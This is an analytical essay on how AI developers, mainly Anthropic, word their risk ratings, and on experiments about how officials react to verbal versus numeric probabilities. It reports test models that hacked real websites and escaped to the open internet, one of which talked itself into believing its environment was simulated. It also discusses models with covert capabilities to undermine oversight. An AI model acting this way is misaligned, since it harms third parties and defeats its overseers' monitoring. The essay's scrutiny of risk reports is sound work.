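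A single word can also cover a large change. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new biological or chemical weapons. By June, it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such groups and materially raise their chances of success. Its strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. In 16 hours, the teams did work that graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

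Anthropic still rated the risk "low", and this may be right, since the rating concerns risk after safeguards and Fable 5 came with new software that blocks advanced biological research. But a reader can't tell from the rating how much of the danger the safeguards removed. In the most informative passage of the accompanying discussion, Anthropic writes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not believe such states currently prioritize this. An executive who believed they do would have good reason to reject the rating.

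In August, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after learning that one of the safeguards behind the rating had not been working for everyone. Over eleven months, the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models were no more capable than anyone had thought, so repeating the capability tests would not have revealed the mistake.

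### From "very low" to "low"

The misalignment rating has the longest history. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic worries most that a model used heavily inside a powerful organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

In a practice report in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost the same. In April, the company gave Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can at least tell from this that Anthropic considered the risk higher, but not how much higher.

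The update gives one number, for the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The update doesn't give a number for how likely such sabotage is. In that example, a reader who takes "very low" to mean one in a thousand would put the added risk of catastrophe at 0.001 percentage points, while a reader who takes it to mean one in twenty would put it at 0.05, fifty times as much.

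A decision maker could learn more from the report's list of findings, which identifies what to fix before approving the next model. Anthropic had discovered errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a passage about the future because critics objected that it seemed to promise an achievable way to deal with alignment risk in general. Anthropic said it had meant only the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview, so it narrowed the text to those and left the rating unchanged. For someone deciding how fast to build the next model, the correction mattered more than a change of rating would have, because it withdrew an apparent assurance about models that nobody had tested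 yet.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, accidentally gave two different ratings of misalignment risk. The summary put the risk at "low", while the detailed section on page 52 put it at "very low". Anthropic's judgement had not changed, and it corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, sixteen days after publication. Until then, an executive who read only the summary would have come away with a different rating from a colleague who read the detailed section. The next official rating, in August, happened to be "low", so someone who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have noticed no change.

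### Why the rating changed in August

In the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it made the August change because it had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It had not discovered that a model was pursuing dangerous goals. According to thezvi, the company said in the Risk Report that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and it chose "low" out of caution. In Lohn's terms, the plausibility of serious misalignment had risen while belief in it had hardly changed, but the new label would look the same if both had risen.

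The incidents were still serious. Thezvi reports that models Anthropic was testing had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest case dates from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, according to the letter, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated.

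When Anthropic issued its "very low" rating in June, its records already contained at least one incident it had not noticed. The rating depends heavily on the company noticing when models misbehave. In the June card, Anthropic took reassurance from the fact that automated monitoring of internal use had found no overtly malicious actions. The incidents do not directly contradict this, since they happened in tests and not in everyday use. But they weaken the inference that no misbehavior occurred because none was detected. Calling them only a source of uncertainty seems too mild, because they count against one of the rating's main premises.

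The August report sets out its argument as a calculation. A forum post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, takes it apart. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

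Anthropic rates the chance of known misalignment as high because it has seen examples, but it rates the harm and the unprevented share as low. It rates the chance of unknown misalignment in many situations as very low and the unprevented share as "somewhat low". The formula is sound, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied. Readers can judge whether each rating seems reasonable, but they can't check whether the final rating follows from the others.

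Several of the labels also depend on the same claim, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that is wrong, the absence of warning signs proves little, and most of the other ratings no longer hold. The main evidence is that models do badly on tests of hiding their reasoning and actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with such abilities might also recognise the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong and that many of its other claims would then fail.

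thezvi also found an inconsistency that has nothing to do with the incidents. In a separate step, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose as "low". A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part, so the total could not have been "very low" in any case. If the labels mean anything definite, this objection is correct, and "low" was the lowest rating the August argument could support. thezvi would have chosen "medium".

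Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that bad behaviour could spread among AI systems after launch, and that the danger will grow as companies give them lasting memory and let them share more information. Company risk reports, except the one on Mythos Preview, had not explicitly discussed this. If Redwood is right, even a flawless assessment before launch would only weakly support a "low" risk rating, because the models it examined would not yet have picked up bad behaviour from one another.

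### What outsiders see and may publish

Anthropic removes text from the public version of a Risk Report when the text could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. In the Mythos Preview update, some of the removed text is from the passage on experience with earlier models, which is part of the argument for the rating. The February report has an entire appendix that outsiders can't read. Anthropic's technical staff and an internal Stress-Testing Team can see the full text, and the team's members comment on whether each removal is appropriate.

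Outside reviewers have had varying access. For its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic showed all the removed text to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked for its opinion on the removals, and published METR's review alongside the report. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised the removed text to "some external reviewers". When it introduced its current policy, Anthropic said that reviewers would get a complete or nearly complete report and would publicly assess its reasoning and decisions, according to quotations collected by AI for Less Suffering.

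METR has used this freedom to disagree. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument behind one of the February ratings, using unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support a "very low" risk. This conclusion is about the argument, so the risk could still be very low. But a weak argument gives an executive a reason to collect more evidence before relying on the rating.

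The August report did not require outside review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its Risk Reports by the time its models can automate research, but before then it only "aims" for such reviews. The company could therefore decide whether its models have reached that point without an outside review.

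Developers' summaries can also leave out the caveats in outside findings. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had relied partly on information from Anthropic, and would have needed more time, tests and information to make a more confident assessment. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic wrote only that METR's testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion. That is accurate, but because the tests set no upper limit, they would also have been consistent with a considerably more capable model.

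### What a reader could bet on

Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "low" can't easily bet on it, because the word has no fixed meaning and catastrophes are rare. They could more easily bet on METR's finding about research projects by choosing some projects, giving the model several weeks and checking the results.

Anthropic also has a number of this kind, from an internal test that thezvi describes. The test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% would be able to replace its research staff. Readers could bet on when a model will reach 85%, and an executive could decide in advance what to do if one reaches 75%. The test is only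 a rough guide, since Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considers it slightly more capable overall.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their conclusions on thresholds for what a model can do. People who disagreed with OpenAI's finding about Astra could argue over the written definition and run their own tests. A threshold can also change what a company does. OpenAI slowed Astra's release while still unsure whether the model met the threshold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But decision makers can learn little from a threshold about how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.

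Anthropic's ratings address the remaining danger, but it is unclear how they affect its decisions. Axios reports that the company raised its misalignment rating in August without slowing its development overall. That may have been reasonable if "low" was still acceptable. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because the risks were low, but it did not say what level of risk would make the work fail.

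Developers could make their ratings easier to test by adding predictions about smaller events. In June, for example, Anthropic could have stated how likely it was that its monitoring had missed a serious incident in the previous six months. The answer would have been public by the end of July.

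## Experiments on how officials and managers react to probabilities

Whether a developer writes "low" or "2%" matters only if the difference changes what somebody does. Researchers have measured such effects, but never with an AI release. Their participants include colonels considering a hostage rescue, aid officials reading about school enrolment, and students guessing when the Suez Canal opened. Each result needs some argument before it can be applied to an executive reading a Risk Report.

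### A hostage rescue in words and in numbers

Of these experiments, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) studied the decision most like releasing a model. It surveyed 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were American officers around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

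The officials read that ISIS was holding three American aid workers, that analysts had traced them to a compound in Syria, and that special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Half of the officials got the analysts' estimates in words, such as "likely", and half got percentages, such as 65%. They all then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

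The 199 officials at one of the colleges were more cautious when probabilities were given in numbers rather than words. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Each difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording. Intelligence agencies often avoid percentages because they fear the opposite effect, that a number will make a guess look scientific and embolden readers.

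The 208 officials at the other college read three stories, about the rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, each of which came in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Across all of these, numbers lowered support by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. They lowered it by 0.92 points in the neutral version of the rescue, which the first college had also read. Numbers therefore lowered support for that version in both groups of officials, but there is little sign of an effect on officials in the others. A sample of 1,458 online workers showed a clearer overall drop of 0.45 points.

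Friedman and colleagues also converted the words to numbers in a way that doesn't match how readers usually understand them. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each expression, and used a round number near the middle of each part. The last column below shows typical readings from an older review of many studies, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper.

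| Event | Words | Number shown instead | Usual reading of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the rescue succeeds | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers come to harm | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians come to harm | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Officials who saw numbers were therefore judging a raid with worse odds. Its chance of success was 52% (0.65 × 0.80), compared with about 59% under the usual reading of the words, and the risk to civilians was twice as high. Some of the extra caution may have been a sensible response to this difference. However, officials who saw words were also shown a scale on which "unlikely" was the third of seven steps. This may have led them to read it as a higher probability than usual, but nobody can say how much higher.

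For an AI release, the choice to "act" or "wait for more information" corresponds to launching or testing further. The study doesn't support the fear that a percentage would embolden an executive, so this is a poor reason for a developer to write "low" instead. But the study can't show that numbers would make executives more careful, partly because the officials were rating a story rather than ordering a raid. The probabilities in the neutral version of the rescue story were also all at least 35%, which is high enough to make it hard to overlook that things may go wrong. An estimate of catastrophic harm might be 0.1%, which could be more reassuring than "very low but not negligible".

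Friedman and colleagues ran a second experiment, on people who produce estimates. The 208 officials and another group of online workers gave probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who picked one of the seven expressions, mainly because they too often gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%. The gap depends on how one converts the words into numbers, and it falls to 6% with the usual readings. The better half of the forecasters showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would remove most of the problem, since others have found that even an hour of it reduces overconfidence. A developer that wants its testers to report percentages should probably let them practise first on questions with known answers.

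### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Verbal estimates of probability have long caused misunderstandings in intelligence work. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him that he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent and his colleagues had discussed the text together and agreed on every word, but when he then asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, as he recalled in a 1964 essay.

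This anecdote involved only a handful of people, but larger experiments have found similar results. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a numerical range to each of its probability words. Readers interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

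The result probably carries over to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on high stakes or on feedback. Meeting every week may not give executives a shared vocabulary, since Kent's colleagues hadn't developed one. It is less clear which way readers will err. If they pull words towards the middle of the scale, someone who reads that a risk is "very low" may imagine a *larger* risk than the writer did. Labels like Anthropic's could then frighten one reader and reassure another without either knowing that they disagreed. A company could easily check for this by asking everyone who approves a release to write down the number they took the label to mean.

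### Good news and wide margins

People who understand an estimate correctly may still change their beliefs too much or too little in response to it. Vivalt and Coville studied this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) with 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers and people who run aid programmes.

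Participants first estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects to show how sure they were. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies and gave their estimates again. The experimenters chose at random whether the results were better or worse than participants had expected, and whether the margins of error were narrow, wide or missing.

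There is a standard answer to how far a person should move:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (study result − old belief)

Here *k*, the weight of the new evidence, is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation or, for the study, of the standard error. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a gain of 4. If the study's standard error is also 1, *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, and she should now expect 3 points. If the standard error is 3, *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, and she should expect only 2.2.

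Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. Good news roughly doubled the odds that they would move more than halfway to the new result. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error, moving by similar amounts whether it was narrow or wide. This second finding is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The data are also noisy. Only 55% of the weights participants gave the new result fell between 0 and 1, where a consistent reader's would be. When Vivalt and Coville analyzed only those, the preference for good news could have been due to chance.

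They then simulated a typical participant reading six studies in a row. She would expect a gain of 4.5 points, slightly more than the 4.1 an unbiased reader would expect. She would also be much too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

Policymakers started out with higher and more certain expectations than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the professions in how they learned from new evidence, but they could easily have missed one because the sample included only about 80 policymakers.

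Participants did respond to uncertainty when they had a useful way to act on it. In a separate part of the experiment, 308 of them divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error for the cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. Executives might likewise respond better to an inconclusive test result if their approval form offered "pay for another month of testing" as well as "launch" and "don't launch".

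A test that finds no danger is good news for someone who wants to launch. The laboratory trial of novices discussed earlier gave a reassuring result with a wide margin of error. If executives learn the way the participants in these experiments did, they will move too far towards "safe" after such a trial. Vivalt and Coville found that people take better account of precision when they see the sample size instead of a confidence interval. A summary of the novice trial could therefore say that only about nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, which most readers will recognise as very few.

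It is less certain that executives would lean towards good news at all. *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) reports an experiment that shows a strong preference for good news, but notes that earlier studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the bias. *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people already convinced of man-made warming change their minds far more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news. An executive who joined an AI company because she feared the technology may do the same, and overreact to an alarming test. A company's bias would then depend on who was in charge.

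### Someone else's number

In the aid experiment, the evidence came from a study. Executives usually get their estimates from colleagues, and psychologists have a simple way to measure how much people listen to each other. A person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate, and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

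Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students for the dates of fifteen historical events and paid a bonus for accuracy. The students could revise their estimates after hearing another student's. They gave this advice an average weight of 0.27, meaning that they moved 27% of the way toward it. For example, a student who thought that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then heard 1830 would settle on 1885. Since the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, the best simple policy would have been to move halfway, a weight of 0.5. All but two of the students gave the advice less weight than that.

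*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a higher average weight of 0.39. The weight rose to 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested good advice and fell to 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The true average may be somewhat lower, because small experiments with weak effects seem to be missing from the published studies.

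If an executive puts the chance of some harm at 1%, hears 10% from her testers and gives their estimate a weight of 0.3, she ends up at 3.7%. But people may think about probabilities in ratios. If she moves 30% of the way on a logarithmic scale, she ends up at about 2%. The experiments mostly concern dates, prices and similar quantities, so we can't tell from them which is more realistic.

An average can also hide large differences between people. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the answers gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less, and 22% gave it 0.7 or more. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model advice-taking in two stages: a person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, chooses a weight in between. When a single executive approves a release, her choice among these three matters a great deal, and an average weight of 0.3 is a poor guide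 to it.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the evidence for their own view but see only the adviser's conclusion. This fits his finding that better-informed students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of only 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. But this may not be the whole explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants still trusted themselves too much despite getting feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, being told outright how good they and the adviser were.

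If Yaniv is even partly right, a developer should be able to make a Capabilities Report more influential by including the testers' reasons, along with the best arguments against their conclusion, instead of the conclusion alone. Conversation might also help. In 111 of the 129 samples in Bailey's review, participants dealt with their adviser through a computer, and in only two did they meet face to face. A release committee, by contrast, can question its testers for as long as it likes.

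Unlike the executive, the testers have spent weeks with the model, so she should probably move more than halfway to their estimate. Giving it a weight of 0.3 would be a bigger mistake for her than for a student. But she may have no number in mind before she reads the report, whereas the experimenters made everyone commit to one first, which could itself have made people reluctant to move.

Yaniv's students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice. Hearing the advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and weighting it better would have cut the remaining error by only a few per cent. Discounting can matter more in a release decision, because the decision can depend on whether an estimate is above a limit. If a company won't accept more than a 5% chance of the harm, the executive above would release the model based on her estimate of 3.7%, but not if she had accepted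 her testers' estimate of 10%.

The most worrying result for a developer is that better-informed people gave less weight to surprising advice. In a second experiment with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from the student's first answer. The better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own view and 0.17 to advice far from it. The other half showed no such pattern. Discounting distant advice can be reasonable, since an extreme number is more likely to be a mistake. But an executive who knows a lot about AI, expects a harmless model and reacts the same way would give the least weight to a report of dangerous capabilities, which the tests exist to detect.

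### After a forecast goes wrong

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Keeping people's trust seems even harder for statistical forecasts than for human advisers.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with almost 2,400 people. In the first, 361 visitors to a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used details from real students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and could bet a bonus on either their own predictions or a statistical model's. Some first went through fifteen practice cases in which they saw the model's predictions next to the true results.

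The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the admissions task and about 90% larger in a second task, about air travel. Yet participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat them. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

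The earlier paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others often cite the earlier paper as if it were about algorithms in general, and they report that people generally prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

In AI development, people see some kinds of error and not others. The experts who thought no model would match top virologists before 2030 were visibly wrong within months. An executive who remembers this may distrust their estimates of an epidemic as well. A false alarm would be another visible error, or would look like one. Suppose testers give a 10% chance of serious misuse, the company launches anyway, and nothing happens. A well-calibrated tester will have that experience nine times out of ten, but to the executive, it may look like crying wolf. (This is an inference from the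 experiments; nobody has tested it on AI estimates.)

The comparison with Dietvorst's experiments is limited because most capability estimates come from people, whose mistakes the participants forgave more easily than an algorithm's. The result applies more directly to estimates from a Bayesian network or from simulated experts like those in the cyberattack study. The participants also lost money by rejecting a forecaster that was demonstrably better than they were. No one has shown that estimates of catastrophic risk are better than an executive's own judgement, so an executive who rejects one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

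*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use a forecast if they can change it slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and finds a modest average effect of 0.23. Letting executives adjust the testers' number might therefore make them take it more seriously, but it would also give them an easy way to lower it. A company that tries this should keep both numbers on file, along with the reason for the change.

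### Challenger

In all these experiments, participants answered alone or nearly alone and risked at most a smaller bonus. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a single case without a control group, but it shows what happened to an estimate as it passed through an organisation when lives were at stake.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA staff put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

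He found a similar gap for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center thought the chance of a failure was about 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. Rank did not explain all of the disagreement, since engineers at the company that built the engines said 1 in 10,000 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle missions, a rate much closer to the pessimists' estimate. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per mission, the expected number of losses would have been 1.35. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

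The managers seem to have based their figure on a requirement that flights succeed, rather than lowering the engineers' figure. NASA had argued that success was "necessarily" almost certain because the flights carried people, and Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance of success *was* close to 100% or that it ought to be. Earlier flights also reassured managers, even though rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged, because each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. An AI company could reason the same way after a series of model releases without a disaster.

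On a call the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to fly. The forecast was for a freezing night, and they feared the cold would stiffen the boosters' seals. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. After that launch, they had found the worst signs of leaking gas. NASA managers attacked the evidence, which was patchy. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, voted without the engineers, and then recommended launching.

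Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that a contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe and couldn't do so.

Shifting the burden of proof can determine whether a model launches even if no one changes their estimate. Suppose testers think there is an 80% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The company will hold the model back if it requires 95% confidence that the model is safe before launching, but will launch if it requires 95% confidence that the model is dangerous before holding it back. When OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it "cannot rule out" the ability, it places the burden on whoever wants to launch. The *Challenger* disaster shows that such a rule may give way late in the process, under pressure from people who want to keep the launch date.

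Nobody on the call before the Challenger launch gave a probability that the O-ring seals would fail. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used records of earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. A figure like that might have been harder to dismiss than the charts shown on the call, but managers who put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 might have disputed it too.

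The Challenger case is well known because it ended badly, so it should be interpreted with care. Engineers must have objected before other launches that went well, and no commission investigated those. NASA also had 24 earlier shuttle flights and recovered hardware to examine, which is far more evidence than an AI company has about a catastrophe that has never happened. The lesson about the burden of proof carries over best, because a company can put in writing before a release who has to prove what, and an outsider can check afterwards whether that changed.

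### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment, survey or tabletop exercise (a role-played response to an imagined crisis) seems to have given AI executives or officials a capability estimate and recorded what they decided. In role-playing games about AI, such as Intelligence Rising, players lead companies and governments through a technological race, but so much happens at once that nobody could isolate the effect of one estimate.

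*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses a related question. It proposes tests of whether a decision maker understands a safety decision's purpose, its effects and the consequences if it is wrong. These tests would be useful because an executive can't use an estimate she has misunderstood. In the paper's worked example, though, both the claim that the decision maker understands the decision and the argument for that claim are still missing.

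*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release mathematically as a game. A panel of language models reads benchmark results and estimates what the old and new AI systems can do. Outsiders can't observe what delay and defence would cost a company, so the paper tries a range of values and looks for those at which the company faces a real choice. A game model like this can show what would benefit a rational developer, but an experiment would have to test whether actual managers behave that way.

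The experiment would not be very hard to design. Each participant would get a realistic file on a fictional model, with test results, safeguards, expected benefits and a launch date. The test results would be the same for everyone, but the researchers would randomly choose whether each participant's file expressed the risk as a label, a percentage, a percentage with a range, or Lohn's pair of belief and plausibility. To avoid the flaw in the hostage study, the researchers would first ask a separate group what number they took the label to mean, and use that number in the other versions.

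Some participants would read that the risk was ten times higher than the others were told, and would see test results consistent with that estimate. If they made the same decisions as the other participants, the estimate would have had no influence, even if they discussed it seriously. The researchers could also vary whether the company was offering the model as a service or publishing its weights, and whether the rules required proof that the model was safe or proof that it was dangerous.

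Participants would choose between a full launch, a restricted release, more tests and no release. Before opening the file, they would state the highest probability of the harm at which they would still launch. Afterwards, they would give their own estimate and explain any difference from the testers'. This would help to show whether participants dispute the testers' estimate or discount it, which their choice alone doesn't reveal. A participant who lowers the estimate without giving a reason, or who accepts it and launches even though it exceeds her limit, is either discounting the risk or has changed her limit without saying so. A follow-up question could establish which.

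Finding enough people would be the main difficulty. To detect an effect as large as the one in the hostage study, with the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, researchers would need about 63 people for each version of the file. Four versions would take about 250 people, and detecting an effect half as large would take about 1,000. Probably no more than a few dozen people have approved the release of a leading AI model, so most participants would have to be officials, or managers in fields such as medicine and aviation who are used to approving dangerous things. A smaller group of AI executives could each judge several files, to see whether they respond differently from the other participants.

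An experiment with a fictional launch would probably understate any pressure to discount the testers' estimates, because a fictional launch has no competitors or investors. Companies could study their real release decisions with little extra work. Before each release, everyone with a say in the decision would write down the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, once before reading the testers' report and once after. After ten or twenty releases, the company would know how much decision makers' estimates change after reading the report. It could publish the averages without revealing anything about the models.

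## Limits on capability and limits on risk

An executive who reads the estimate before deciding what is acceptable can always set the limit slightly above it. Developers try to prevent this by setting limits in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The companies could define the thresholds by what a model can do, by how much risk it creates, or in some other way.

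Biological weapons show the difference. OpenAI has a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known weapon. With a risk threshold, a company could instead refuse any release that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. (This figure is invented, since no large developer publishes one.)

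Testers can check the capability threshold by watching novices work with the model. Checking the risk threshold also requires estimating how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them would use this model, and how often the safeguards would stop them. Better safeguards can bring a release below the risk threshold without changing whether the model crosses the capability threshold.

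### From acceptable harm to a test score

Koessler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. A company can keep every model below its capability thresholds and still cause unacceptable harm if it set those thresholds in the wrong place. A limit on risk applies to the harm itself. It would also help the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and let engineers choose safeguards instead of following a list that may soon be out of date. A written limit also makes it harder for the company to decide, as a launch date approaches, that whatever risk the testers have found is acceptable.

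But the same limit could corrupt the estimates. Staff who know that a launch needs a figure below 0.1 can adjust many uncertain inputs to reach it, and Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. NASA's managers seem to have taken their 1 in 100,000 from a requirement, so they may have arrived at an artificially low figure without meaning to deceive anyone.

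Setting a risk threshold is also a moral decision. The company has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to spend on avoiding harm, and decide how to act when it is unsure about these. A single threshold for average risk may not be enough. US oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these choices. But a company without a risk threshold still accepts an unstated amount of risk with every launch.

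They advise using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Similarly, US nuclear regulators use limits on risk to determine which safety measures are adequate.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.010% chance of success without AI. The company will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack. Its experts estimate what models of different ability would do:

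| Share of laboratory steps a novice completes with the model | Chance that one group succeeds | Increase in the yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.012% | 0.02 points |
| 50% | 0.015% | 0.05 points |
| 80% | 0.050% | 0.40 points |

The increase reaches the limit between 50% and 80%, so the company could cautiously set its capability threshold at 50%. It could also use the estimates to work out how strong the safeguards have to be above that threshold. A model at 80% adds four times the acceptable risk, so the safeguards would have to keep at least three out of four groups from getting its help.

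If there are 100 groups instead of ten, even the weakest model adds about 0.2 points, and the threshold is much too high. Any mistake in the risk estimate carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see. A tester who later finds that novices complete 45% of the steps will report that the model is clearly below the threshold.

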